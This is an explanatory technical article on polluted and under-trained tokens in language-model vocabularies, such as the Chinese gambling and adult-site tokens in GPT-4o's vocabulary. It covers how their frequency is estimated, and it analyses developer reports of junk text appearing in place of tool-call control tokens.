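| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% | 6 |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.77% | 2 |
| MiniCPM | 6 | 5.77% | 2 |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The percentages for Llama 3 and MiniCPM look high only because each has about a hundred Chinese tokens of that length. The counts for the other vocabularies are also too high. DeepSeek's six "adult" tokens include the ordinary terms for "sex life" and "sexual disease", and a word that can mean "pornographic" or simply "yellow". Its "anomalous" tokens include "亚里士多", which is "Aristotle" without its last character, a leftover of merging like "entucky" that is unrelated to spam. Qwen's list includes *Honor of Kings*, one of China's most popular licensed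 games.

These errors don't undermine the main comparison, because if the detector labels too many tokens as polluted, the real gap between GPT-4o's vocabulary and the others is even wider. According to the paper, GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss models still used GPT-4o's vocabulary in August 2025.

### Can the models read these tokens?

The team then tested ten OpenAI models on polluted and normal Chinese tokens. One prompt, in Chinese, asked for the meaning of the token, and DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the explanation was fully correct. Another asked the model to repeat the token after seeing one worked example, and only an exact copy counted. Six of the ten models show the pattern:

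| Model | Explained, normal | Explained, polluted | Repeated, normal | Repeated, polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.8% | 31.2% | 91.0% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 81.8% | 47.9% | 97.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| o4-mini | 91.4% | 39.7% | 92.6% | 36.8% |

The GPT-4-turbo row is the most informative because that model's older, clean vocabulary splits the same phrases into several ordinary tokens. GPT-4-turbo repeated every phrase, so the strings themselves are evidently not hard to copy. Its score for explaining them fell by 13.9 points, which suggests that names of gambling sites are harder to explain than normal words, however they are tokenized. GPT-4o's score fell by 44.3 points. The difference, about 30 points, is a rough estimate of how much the single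 tokens lowered GPT-4o's score. Because GPT-4-turbo is a different model, retokenizing the phrases for GPT-4o itself would be a better test.

This result supports part of the magazine's warning. When someone types one of these phrases, a model with the polluted vocabulary is much more likely to invent a meaning. But the test covers only prompts that contain the phrases, so it can't show whether GPT-4o answers ordinary Chinese questions worse.

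GPT-4o could copy more than half of the polluted tokens and explain 44% of them. Some of the tokens it handled well, such as "watch online", meet the team's definition of polluted but are also common phrases on respectable sites, so the model probably learned them from normal text.

The team thinks the failures occur because spam was common in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, but absent from the later stages, which teach a model to answer questions. As evidence, they examined a news page in mC4, a public multilingual dataset. The article was normal, but its beginning and end were full of spam, and the lottery name "大发快三" appeared 67 times. One page from somebody else's dataset is weak evidence about OpenAI's training. The explanation also doesn't account well for failed copying, since a token that was common in pre-training would normally have a good embedding before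 the later stages began.

### From a token's number to its frequency

BPE merges the most frequent pair first, so a token with a low number usually stood for a frequent string in the tokenizer's data. The Tsinghua team tried to turn this into a measurement. They trained tokenizers on public datasets, counted how often each token's string occurred, and plotted the count against the token's number. On logarithmic scales the points form a sloping band, which the team described with curves of the form

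F(i) = eᵃ · iᵇ

where F is the estimated frequency of token number i, and a and b come from the data. If b were −1, as in Zipf's law for words, token 200,000 would be half as frequent as token 100,000.

The band is wide, so the team fitted three curves to it by quantile regression. Ordinary regression treats points above and below a curve alike, but quantile regression applies a penalty of τ for each unit that a point lies above the curve and 1 − τ for each unit below. With τ = 0.999, a point above the curve gets 999 times the penalty of a point the same distance below, so the best curve lies above about 99.9% of the points. The team used τ = 0.999 for the upper bound, τ = 0.01 for the lower bound and τ = 0.5 for the middle.

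Whatever the fit, a string can't be more frequent than any string inside it, or less frequent than any string that contains it. In the toy corpus of "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest", "est" occurs nine times, as often as "es" and more often than "newest", which occurs six times. Measured frequencies stayed within these limits. But these are counts of strings, and a leftover like "es" can have a high count without ever being used as a token.

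To test whether curves from one dataset work on another, the team collected Chinese web pages related to 200 normal tokens and ten polluted tokens from each category. They mixed these pages into four datasets, making up 10% of each, and trained a tokenizer on each mixture. Curves from C4 captured 99.8% of the frequencies in the Pile, and curves from the Pile captured 99.7% of those in C4. The method did much worse on Dolma, where curves from the other three datasets captured only 60% to 69%.

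The band between the two bounds contains about 98.9% of the points it was fitted to, so a score of 99% means that two datasets have bands in similar places, not that the method can estimate any one token's frequency precisely. The scores may also be high because all four mixtures contained Chinese pages that the team had collected in the same way, which makes them more alike than OpenAI's data and the Pile are likely to be.

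A more demanding check used mC4. The team estimated what share of its Chinese text consists of polluted tokens, using the middle curve and weighting each token by its size in bytes:

share = Σ F(i) S(i) over polluted tokens / Σ F(i) S(i) over all Chinese tokens

The estimate was 3.13%, almost 50% higher than the 2.14% counted in the dataset itself. That error is tolerable for a rough total, but the breakdown by category was less reliable, according to the paper.

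### One name and half a percent

The team's best-known estimate concerns a Japanese pornographic actress whose Chinese name is token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Three shorter pieces of the name are also tokens. As far as the team could tell, none of the four strings occurs in any other context, so the team had four vocabulary positions to match.

From the token's number, they estimated that the name makes up 0.000085% of the text in GPT-4o's Chinese training data. They then measured how much of the text the name takes up on pages that contain it in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Dividing the first figure by the second gave an estimate that related pages make up 0.5% of the training data. These figures imply that the name takes up about 0.017% of the text on those pages. The name is 15 bytes long, so it appears once in roughly 88,000 bytes, and most of the text in the 0.5%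 is about something else. The 0.5% estimate would halve if the pages OpenAI collected mentioned her twice as often.

As a check, the team mixed such pages into the Pile at a share of 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer. The full name became token 181,497, within 3% of its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and the three shorter pieces were also close to their GPT-4o positions. Higher and lower shares gave clearly different positions. This is a sensible test, partly because four positions are harder to match than one.

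But the test doesn't seem to measure the same thing as the estimate. The formula gives a share of the Chinese text, while the experiment set a share of the whole dataset, because the Pile is almost entirely English. If a tenth of OpenAI's data was Chinese, the two would differ by a factor of ten. The experiment also used the Pile in place of OpenAI's dataset, which OpenAI has never described. The 0.5% is best treated as a guess at the order of magnitude, and the team calls it a speculation that it can't verify.

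The paper also states that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as "您好", a polite "hello" (token 188,633), but this is probably a mistake. The two token numbers differ by only 1.4%, so with b near −1 the curve would give them almost equal frequencies. For position alone to produce a ratio of 2.6, b would have to be about −67. The ratio more likely comes from weighting by size, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two, a ratio of 2.5. In that case, the 2.6 compares amounts of text, and the two strings would have occurred about equally often. It would still be strange for the name to be as common as the greeting in a sample of Chinese, although "您好" is the formal greeting and the everyday one, "你好", is a different string.

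### Did the model ever see the spam?

A token's number depends on the data used to build the tokenizer, so even a perfect estimate wouldn't reveal what data GPT-4o was trained on. Sander Land, co-author of *Fishing for Magikarp*, told MIT Technology Review that developers often keep removing spam during the months of training. On this view, the lottery tokens come from text that OpenAI later removed, and the model fails on them because it wasn't trained on them. A commenter on Language Log made the same objection to the press coverage and added that such tokens would waste space in the vocabulary but hardly bias the model.

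The weights of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025, suggest that OpenAI did not remove all the spam from the training data. About 936 of the model's token embeddings have a length of only around 2. Most belong to reserved entries or to bytes that never occur in valid text, so these tokens apparently never appeared in training, and weight decay shrank their embeddings. The spam tokens should be in this group if OpenAI had removed all the spam, but some have lengths of around 200, among the highest of any non-English tokens and not far below " code" at 243.7.

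Behaviour gives more direct evidence. A model that has never met a token has no way to work out which characters it stands for, so a correct translation implies some exposure to it. GPT-5, two smaller versions of it and the two gpt-oss models each had four attempts at translating Chinese tokens with especially long embeddings, most of them spam, and naming their language. Of the 49 listed results for GPT-5, 18 were right all four times and 19 were wrong all four times. Claude 4, which has a different vocabulary, always answered correctly. Here are some of the results for GPT-5:

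| Token | Rough meaning | Embedding length in gpt-oss | Correct answers from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 这里只有精品 | "Only fine things here" | 212.4 | 4 of 4 |
| 彩娱乐彩票 | "Colour entertainment lottery" | 207.7 | 0 of 4 |
| 久久综合网 | Apparently an adult website | 204.5 | 4 of 4 |
| 北京赛车怎么 | "How to … Beijing racing", a betting game | 201.2 | 0 of 4 |
| 大香蕉网 | Apparently an adult website | 199.8 | 4 of 4 |
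| 无码不卡高清免费v | "Uncensored, no lag, HD, free" | 194.8 | 0 of 4 |

These answers make it likely that GPT-5's training data contained at least some of the phrases. The data needn't have included the spam sites, because the phrases also occur in spam repositories on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and in lists of words that moderators block. Tokens with more search hits on GitHub tended to get more correct answers, with a rank correlation of 0.45 (1 would be perfect agreement). This is consistent with GitHub being a source, but phrases that are common on GitHub are probably common elsewhere too. Cai's list of the longest tokens was also on GitHub from May 2024, so later models may have learned some of these phrases from people discussing GPT-4o's vocabulary.

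The table also shows that embedding length is a poor measure of exposure. The lottery phrase has a longer embedding (207.7) than two phrases that GPT-5 always translated, yet GPT-5 never got it right. Both gpt-oss models also failed to translate it, even though the lengths come from that model family. A short embedding may well indicate an unused token, but among tokens with long embeddings, length doesn't show which ones the models can translate.

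Spam tokens with long embeddings could have appeared in the training data a handful of times or a great many times. Inferring frequency from length assumes that OpenAI applied weight decay to every embedding and kept input and output embeddings separate. The second assumption is reasonable because there is a separate output matrix, but OpenAI hasn't published the decay settings. Adam also gives rare tokens larger effective steps, so a token that occurred a few hundred times could end up with a longer embedding than a common one. And if a token occurred late in training, its embedding has had less time to shrink.

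### Evidence from the output matrix

The table that gpt-oss uses for writing points in the opposite direction. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, published in May 2026, analyses output matrices with singular value decomposition, which rewrites the matrix W as

W = U S Vᵀ

This finds a set of perpendicular directions in the model's internal state and ranks them by how strongly the output matrix responds to them. S_k is the strength of direction k, and U_vk is how much the score of token v changes along it. The paper then gives every token a single score:

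score(v) = Σₖ S_k |U_vk|

S_k U_vk is the token's k-th coordinate after a rotation of the axes, so adding up the absolute values gives something close to the length of the token's output row. The paper instead presents this sum as a measure of how much the token's row lies along the dominant directions.

The average token score in gpt-oss-120b is 9.95. Reserved entries that decode to nothing score about 0.63. A dense group of Chinese lottery and gambling tokens scores about 0.87, so by this measure the model has barely learned to write them. The group also includes "植物百科通", a harmless phrase about a plant encyclopedia that users had already reported as a glitch token.

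The spam tokens thus seem to have long embeddings and very short output rows. This could happen if the model read the phrases without having to predict them, as can occur in instruction tuning, where developers often compute the loss only on the model's answer and leave out the user's message. Alternatively, because GPT-4o's vocabulary has hundreds of gambling tokens, the lottery tokens with low output scores could be mostly different from the ones with long embeddings. A list of both measurements for each token would show whether they are.

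OpenAI probably removed most of the spam before training gpt-oss and GPT-5, which would explain the short output rows and the many failures, but some phrases seem to have got through or come in from elsewhere. GPT-4o's training data may have been different, and nobody outside OpenAI can examine its weights.

### Offensive words in Qwen

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* bases its claim that offensive words were over-represented in Qwen2.5-1.5B's training data on the 30 strongest directions in the output matrix. For each direction, the author lists the 20 tokens with the highest values of U. Several of Qwen's lists contained words the author considered too offensive to print. The lists were similar before and after instruction tuning, so the author concludes that the words came from pre-training and that later safety training didn't remove them.

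The evidence for over-representation is slight. Only one of the three models studied, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had such lists. The words are available only on request, so readers can't judge from the paper whether they are slurs, spam or ordinary sexual terms. The study includes no count of how often the words occur in any dataset.

The groups are also loose. The paper measures the cosine similarity of the output rows in each list, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Qwen's offensive lists score below 0.20 and mix words from unrelated subjects, while its lists of Korean characters score about 0.6. The sign of each direction is also arbitrary. Multiplying a column of U and the matching column of V by −1 leaves W unchanged but puts the tokens from the other end of the direction at the top of the list. An offensive word can therefore appear in the list in one run but not in another, with the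 same weights.

The results for Gemma-2-2B raise a more basic doubt about whether a strong direction shows that its words were frequent in the training data. Gemma's strongest direction is full of old English spellings such as "itfelf" and "Houfe", where the f stands for the long s that printers used before the nineteenth century. The similarity within that list is about 0.88. The author takes this as a sign that Google trained Gemma on a large volume of historical books. But tokens that Gemma hardly ever had to write would also have rows that point almost the same way, because training pushes all of those rows in a common direction. This explanation is more plausible because other strong directions in Gemma contain odd fragments of computer code and template text. If rarely used tokens can dominate the strongest direction in Gemma, they could also produce a strong direction in Qwen. It would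 be better to count Qwen's words in a large public crawl and test whether Qwen can repeat and explain them.

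## Why do models sometimes write junk tokens that nobody typed?

A model can write a junk token by chance, because softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability at every step. Providers can remove nearly all of that risk by excluding the least likely tokens from sampling. Chance is a poor explanation for the Chinese gambling phrases that OpenAI's models wrote in 2026 where they should have called a tool. The phrases seem to appear in place of control tokens, which mark where the parts of a message begin and end, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed a cause.

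### Many small chances

Suppose a vocabulary contains 2,000 junk tokens, and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a billion at every step. The chance of picking any of them at a given step is 2,000 × 10⁻⁹, or two in a million. Over an answer of n tokens, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000002)ⁿ

A 1,000-token answer would then have about a 0.2% chance, or 1 in 500, of containing a junk token. A coding agent that writes 100,000 tokens would have an 18% chance of producing one. These figures are invented, and in a real model the probabilities change greatly from step to step.

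The temperature setting also affects how likely junk tokens are. The program that runs the model divides every score by the temperature T before applying softmax, which raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. If the best token has a probability of 0.5 and a junk token has one in a billion, the ratio of junk to best is 2 × 10⁻⁹. At T = 0.5 the ratio falls to 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and at T = 2 it rises to about 0.00004. At temperature 0, a junk token can appear only if it has the highest score.

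Developers can also exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, for example 50. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, and drops the rest. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 and 0.999 as typical values of p for its Claude models. In the invented example, the tokens ranked above the junk already add up to more than 0.999, so either value would remove all 2,000 junk tokens. Neither method helps if something has raised a junk token's probability to, say, 5%.

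One junk token makes another more likely, because the model predicts each token from all the text so far. If the model learned the token from spam pages, more spam is likely to follow. If it hardly learned the token, the text no longer resembles anything in its training data, and the model's next prediction is less reliable. If each junk token leads to another with probability q, the average run has 1/(1 − q) tokens, which is 2 if q is 0.5 and 20 if q is 0.95. Models also tend to continue repetition, so q can rise as the run grows, until the model writes the same thing over and over.

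Most single errors probably don't go that far. When a fault made Claude write wrong tokens in 2025, Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

### Gambling phrases where a tool call should be

Developers often connect a model to tools, such as programs that search a database or edit a file. To use a tool, the model writes a block with the tool's name and arguments, usually in a data format called JSON. The provider's software recognises the block and runs the tool, and the user normally sees only the result. In several threads on OpenAI's developer forum in 2026, people reported that the block appeared as ordinary text with Chinese lottery phrases inside it, and that the tool didn't run.

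The earliest dated report, from 23 January 2026, is about GPT-5.2. In *Gpt-5.2 is not following the specified response format, and includes weird tokens*, a developer describes an assistant that takes patients' phone calls. The model had to write short commands, such as one that saves the caller's number. It wrote valid commands but added junk after them, such as "乐盈" (roughly "happy profit").

The developer listed 21 strings that kept appearing, including Chinese gambling terms, the Thai for "thirty-one", fragments of Armenian and Georgian words, and scraps of code. The developer also used GPT-5.2 to grade the assistant's answers. When describing the junk, the grader wrote a seemingly endless series of invisible control characters. According to the developer, GPT-4.1 never did any of this. GPT-4.1 has the same vocabulary as GPT-4o, including all the spam tokens, so those tokens aren't enough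 to cause the fault.

In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported similar text from OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The forum's thread numbers suggest that this report was posted at about the same time. OpenAI's systems had flagged one response, and another time the agent had written the characters into a file. The captured output repeats the name of the agent's file-editing tool twelve times, followed each time by different junk and usually then the word "json".

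Another user added a log dated 20 February from a newer model, GPT-5.3-Codex. After finishing a message in Japanese about a test plan, the agent should have run a command to get the date. Instead, it printed the command at the end of the message, with a lottery phrase in the middle.

A developer using the chat version of GPT-5.2 had a more expensive failure. The model was supposed to call a tool named create_hypothesis, but it listed gambling sites and then repeated the tool's name until the developer restarted the server. OpenAI charged for the output. The developer reported this incident twice between 20 February and 18 March, once in Ryan_Rosztoczy1's thread and once in a separate post, *Is ChatGPT hacked?* ChatGPT couldn't translate the Chinese text afterwards, but Google's Gemini could. ChatGPT's failure is consistent with the tests in which OpenAI's models failed to explain about half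 of their polluted tokens.

The problem continued in GPT-5.4. *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, posted some time between March and late July, describes failures in a system already serving customers. The model printed the details of a health insurance plan among gambling phrases and never ran the tool that should have saved them. The developer said the failures had begun the week before, although the developer had changed nothing. A second company replied that its clients were affected too and that its own workaround was unstable.

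The junk did less harm in the last of these threads, *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, which was posted no later than 25 August. OpenAI's coding agent completed its scheduled tasks and reported on them normally, but some reports ended with internal status data and an unrelated "久久" (literally "a long time", and part of the names of some adult sites) or "天天彩票" ("lottery every day").

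Many of the phrases in these threads are single tokens in the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, such as "东臣" (apparently a brand name) and "平台总代理" ("general agent for the platform"). GPT-5 translated "平台总代理" correctly in all four attempts and "东臣" in none, so the junk that newer models write isn't limited to tokens that GPT-5 failed to translate.

All of this comes from a handful of user threads, and none of the users ran a controlled test. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the fault occurs. OpenAI's support account replied in Ryan_Rosztoczy1's thread, first asking whether other models behaved the same way and later asking for the identifiers of affected requests, but it named no cause. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an explanation elsewhere.

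### Bad luck or missing control tokens?

Random sampling from the tail doesn't fit these reports well. The developer of the phone assistant had set the temperature to 0, which should exclude tail tokens. The junk also appeared right after the tool's name, both in the February log and in other users' threads. The Japanese message in that log and the failed command after it came to 315 tokens, so a single random error would have landed in that position about once in 300 times. Users were more likely to notice and report junk that broke a tool than junk in the middle of a paragraph, but that probably can't explain such a regular pattern.

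The phone assistant's 21 strings and the 18 phrases in the create_hypothesis output also share two Thai entries, "thirty-one" and "read the full message". If the models had drawn evenly from 2,000 junk tokens, two lists of that size would share only about 0.2 entries on average. Some junk tokens therefore seem to be much more likely to appear than others.

A user in Ryan_Rosztoczy1's thread suspected that the model was failing to address its message to the tool properly. The February log supports this idea. OpenAI published a message format with its gpt-oss models, in which control tokens separate the parts of a tool call. GPT-5.3-Codex may use a slightly different format, but the printed text follows the published one closely:

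| What the format requires | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| Control tokens that end one message and start the next | "+#+#+#+#+#+" |
| The writer's role and the tool's name | The correct words |
| A control token that introduces the channel | Nothing visible |
| The channel name, "commentary" | "մեկնաբանություն", Armenian for "commentary" |
| A control token that introduces the content type | "天天中彩票不能" ("win the lottery every day" and "cannot") |
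| The content type, "json" | "json" |
| A control token that opens the content | A line break |
| The tool's arguments | A correct command to print the date |

The channel tells OpenAI's software whether a message is private reasoning, a tool call or the final answer. The model wrote junk or nothing in place of the control tokens, but got almost everything else right. Even the Armenian word has the right meaning. The output that Ryan_Rosztoczy1 captured contains a similar hybrid, the Telugu word for "comment" with the English letters "ary" attached.

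The model may have learned these control tokens badly in some situations. In the February log, the failed call had no private reasoning before it, although the previous call had used 488 reasoning tokens. The phone assistant and the GPT-5.4 system ran with reasoning turned off. If most tool calls in training came after reasoning, the model would have trained on fewer calls that started without it. Three reports are too few to establish this, particularly since many developers turn reasoning off to get faster answers.

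### When software blocks the right token

The serving software, which runs the model and delivers its answers, may also have stopped the model from writing a control token. Many systems use constrained sampling, which sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. Suppose the right control token has a probability of 0.99999, and 2,000 junk tokens have a probability of one in a billion each, or 0.0002% together. If the software forbids the control token, only 0.00001 of the probability is left. The junk tokens make up a fifth of that, so their combined chance rises to 20%.

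This could happen even at temperature 0, because the program would take the most probable remaining token, and training does little to determine which token that is. Training lowers each wrong token's score in proportion to its probability, so when the model is almost certain of the right token, the other scores barely change and their order is largely accidental.

The output matrix may explain why a lottery phrase could be the next most likely choice after a control token. In gpt-oss-120b, the output rows of a group of lottery tokens are less than a tenth as long as the average row, judging by the scores in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*. A very short row gives a score near zero whatever the model's internal state. For example, if the right control token scores 30, ordinary words about −5 and lottery tokens about 0, each lottery token has a probability of roughly one in ten trillion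 while the control token is available. Once the software blocks the control token, each lottery token is e⁵, or about 150, times as likely as an ordinary word. These scores are invented and the explanation is a conjecture, which outsiders can't test on GPT-5.2 because its weights are private.

A little direct evidence links the fault to the software's settings. The developer in *Is ChatGPT hacked?* had set the maximum number of tool calls to 0 and turned off parallel calls, which let a model use several tools at once. After removing both settings, the developer couldn't reproduce the fault. The GPT-5.4 system also had parallel calls turned off. But an intermittent fault often disappears for a while on its own, and the developer didn't say how many times they tried. If the fault affects 1% of requests, there is still a 5% chance that 300 requests in a row will show no fault, so a convincing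 test would need at least 300 requests.

OpenAI has had a similar bug before. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that an error in constrained sampling had produced token sequences unlike those the model was trained on, which made GPT-5-Codex switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In the published example, an English explanation of some code continues in fluent Korean on the same subject, so the output wasn't junk. As of 31 October 2025, OpenAI was about to release a fix. The first gambling reports came nearly three months later, so this bug doesn't explain them.

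In a clearer case, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on some of its servers on 25 August 2025 that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might see the Thai word for "hello", which isn't a low-quality token, in the answer, or find obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. It didn't affect Claude models on Amazon's and Google's platforms, so the fault lay in Anthropic's servers and not in the models or their vocabulary.

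A serving fault can also produce wrong tokens at temperature 0, as Anthropic's account shows. In December 2024, the company found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could pick different tokens as the most likely. A later bug ranked tokens completely wrongly for some combinations of model and batch size, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. GPT-5.2's junk at temperature 0 is therefore evidence against random sampling as the cause, but not against a serving fault.

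### Long conversations, learned spam and encoding errors

The user who posted the February log had seen Chinese text only in long conversations. A long session gives the model more chances to make an error, and Tibo reported that Codex performed worse each time it had to summarise a conversation to save space. But when the call in the log failed, the model was reading about 37,800 tokens, only 15% of its 258,400-token limit. Long conversations may make the fault more common, but it evidently can happen when the context is far from full.

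Other users blamed the training data, and one suspected that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on a polluted dataset. If the model were reproducing spam it had learned well, it would probably write more of the advertisement. But in most of the captured text, it writes a phrase of one or two tokens and then returns to "json" or the tool's name. The Armenian fragments and the Thai number aren't gambling spam.

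A different kind of polluted training data would better explain why several models fail in the same way. If OpenAI trained new models on records of earlier models' tool calls, and some of those records contained junk, the new models could have learned to put junk in the same place. However, there is no public evidence of such records.

Someone in the GPT-5.4 thread suggested that the developer's own code was corrupting the text. Programs often garble characters by reading them in the wrong encoding, but this normally produces meaningless symbols. An encoding error is very unlikely to produce correctly written names of Chinese lottery sites.

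Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, the software might block a control token only in certain modes, and the model might then choose phrases that its training had left with unusual scores. They do predict different things, though:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Random sampling from the tail | The logged probability of each first junk token is tiny, and no junk appears at temperature 0 |
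| Poorly learned control tokens | Junk has a high probability at the start of a tool call even when the software blocks nothing |
| Blocked control tokens or another serving fault | Junk disappears when the same model runs on different software |
| Long context | Junk becomes more common when only the length of the earlier conversation increases |
| Polluted records of tool calls | The training data contains the same phrases in the same position |

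OpenAI could run all of these tests, starting with the requests that users identified. Outside developers can vary the settings and conversation length, provided they repeat each version often enough.

### Strange output that has other causes

DeepSeek's V3.1 model, released in August 2025, tended to insert the Chinese character "极" ("extreme") into code. In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a user of the Cursor code editor reported that the character often appeared in file paths, which no longer pointed to the right files. Hugging Face, where DeepSeek publishes its weights, also hosts a discussion of the problem.

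DeepSeek (2025) released an updated model on 22 September and promised "no more random chars". In the model's description, however, DeepSeek claims only to have reduced mixed Chinese and English text and "occasional abnormal characters". Neither the announcement nor the description gives a cause. "极" is a common Chinese character that must have appeared very often in the training data, so it is unlikely to be an under-trained token. The Cursor user said that the new version fixed the problem. Since DeepSeek fixed it by releasing new weights, the model had probably learned the behaviour in training.

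Broken tool calls can also consist entirely of ordinary tokens. In *GPT-5 (API) outputs garbled arguments when streaming tool calls*, a developer asked GPT-5 to look for an anime series using search terms in Japanese and Chinese. JSON allows any character to be written as a code, such as `\u0041` for "A", and GPT-5 filled its search terms with incorrect codes. When a second user reproduced the fault on 1 November 2025, the model added the words "This is garbled" to its search term. The codes are made of common tokens such as "u" and "00", so the tokens didn't cause the fault. Turning off parallel tool calls didn't help, unlike in *Is ChatGPT hacked?*.

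Tests from July 2026 support Hruss's suspicion that Claude Opus 5 writes strange text because it treats some prompts as unfinished. *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) describes 649 test calls through Amazon's platform and 720 directly to Anthropic.

When the whole message was "---", which makes a horizontal line in the formatting language Markdown, Opus 5 often wrote a story, an essay or a technical document, and its answers averaged 1,326 tokens. When the message was two hyphens, which don't make a line in Markdown, Opus 5 correctly replied that the message looked empty. An HTML code that draws the same line didn't trigger the behaviour either. Rare tokens can't explain the behaviour, because all of these strings are extremely common. Nor can a fault in one company's servers, because it appeared on both Amazon's and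 Anthropic's.

Another test showed that the model was continuing the user's text as if the message and its own answer were one document. The message ended with "layout: post", as in the settings at the top of a blog page, and some answers began with "_id" or "_title", turning "post" into "post_id" or "post_title".

Opus 5 stopped writing documents when it was told that it was in a conversation. With no instructions from the developer, it wrote documents in 7 to 10 of 12 calls, depending on the run. With one line explaining that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it wrote none in 24 calls. Even using the lowest count of 7, a difference this large would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. With only the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", the model still wrote documents in 9 of 12 calls.

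This may also explain why people disagreed about whether the behaviour was real. A commenter on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* couldn't reproduce it in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's website, where the company supplies instructions for a conversation, but succeeded through the developer interface. Other commenters thought Anthropic had already fixed the website.

Opus 5 sometimes mishandled the boundaries between parts of a message. In about 1% of the answers that Austin's Nerdy Things collected, the model printed markers that were meant to separate its private reasoning from its reply. In two cases it invented a user message and answered it as if it were real.

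## How much do low-quality tokens matter in ordinary use?

Low-quality tokens probably have little effect on most ordinary requests, because they rarely occur in normal text and the answer seldom depends on them. They matter much more when a model has to interpret or copy a particular string that contains them. The effect also depends on the model's size and the language of the text.

### How often they turn up

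Tang and colleagues looked for glitch tokens in four standard English-language benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science), GSM8K (maths word problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They used 1,000 questions from each of the first three and 164 from HumanEval. The counts below are totals across ten models, so one question can be counted up to ten times. The last column is calculated from their scores for each model.

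| Benchmark | Items with a glitch token | Items where a repair applied | Accuracy on those items | Accuracy after repair | Accuracy on all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 268 (2.7%) | 221 | 57.9% | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 142 (1.4%) | 118 | 75.4% | 77.1% | 81.3% |
| GSM8K | 61 (0.6%) | 49 | 73.5% | 75.5% | 84.7% |
| HumanEval | 124 (7.6%) | 101 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 60.1% |
| Total | 595 (1.9%) | 489 | 66.1% | 66.7% | 73.7% |

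These rates are low, given that the definition of a glitch token is broad enough to cover about 15% of the average vocabulary. If an item has 150 tokens, a rate of 1.9% means one glitch token in about 7,800 tokens of text. If text used every vocabulary entry equally often, glitch tokens would be more than a thousand times as common.

Longer texts are more likely to contain a glitch token. At the same rate, a 10,000-token report would have about a 72% chance of containing at least one. The real chance is probably lower, because a rare string tends to appear several times in one document and not at all in others.

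The repair, which replaced glitch tokens with smaller ones, changed the outcome on seven of the 489 items. Five answers went from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. Tang and colleagues attribute the five gains to questions that depended on the glitch token and describe the two losses as borderline cases. They may be right, but if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 45% of the time.

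A comparison without the repair leads to the same conclusion. The models got 66.1% of the 489 items right, and would have got 66.4% right if they had done as well on them as on each benchmark overall. This is only a rough check, since questions with rare strings may be easier or harder for other reasons.

### When the answer depends on the token

The low cost on benchmarks seems to conflict with the finding that models failed at least one of three practical tasks on 70.7% of sampled glitch tokens. But Tang and colleagues designed those tasks so that the answer depended on the token. For ordinary text, the error rate is roughly a product of three numbers:

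errors per item = (share of items with a glitch token) × (share of those where the answer depends on it) × (failure rate when it does)

The first number is 1.9%. The second can be estimated from the repair, which raised accuracy by 22.6 points on the three practical tasks but by only 0.6 points on the 489 benchmark items. The ratio of these gains suggests that the answer depended on the token in about 2.7% of the benchmark items. The third number is about 55%, the mean error rate on the practical tasks. Multiplying the three gives about 0.03%, or three wrong answers in 10,000 items. This estimate is based on a net gain of three benchmark answers, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

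Understandably, the answer rarely depends on the token. A maths problem about a shop has the same answer if the model misreads the shop's name. A multiple-choice question requires only a letter. HumanEval had the most glitch tokens, probably because code is full of joined-up names and runs of punctuation. But it tests the model's program by running it and checking the results, and the model can choose most of its own variable names.

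Some everyday tasks are less forgiving:

- A customer asks a support assistant about a product whose name contains a glitch token.
- A model writes a database query and has to reproduce the name of a field exactly.
- A coding agent calls a function whose name it can't spell.
- An office worker asks for a contract or a list of serial numbers to be copied without changes.

In the database and coding examples, one wrong character can make the whole task fail. Sometimes the mistake produces an error message that the model can respond to. A wrong name that happens to exist is worse, because the program then reads the wrong field or calls the wrong function without warning.

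These failures also affect users unevenly, which an average rate doesn't show. Suppose 1,000 companies send equal numbers of requests, and one of them sells a product whose name is a glitch token. If all of that company's requests mention the product and no other company's do, the token appears in only 0.1% of requests overall but in every request that company sends.

### Typing errors

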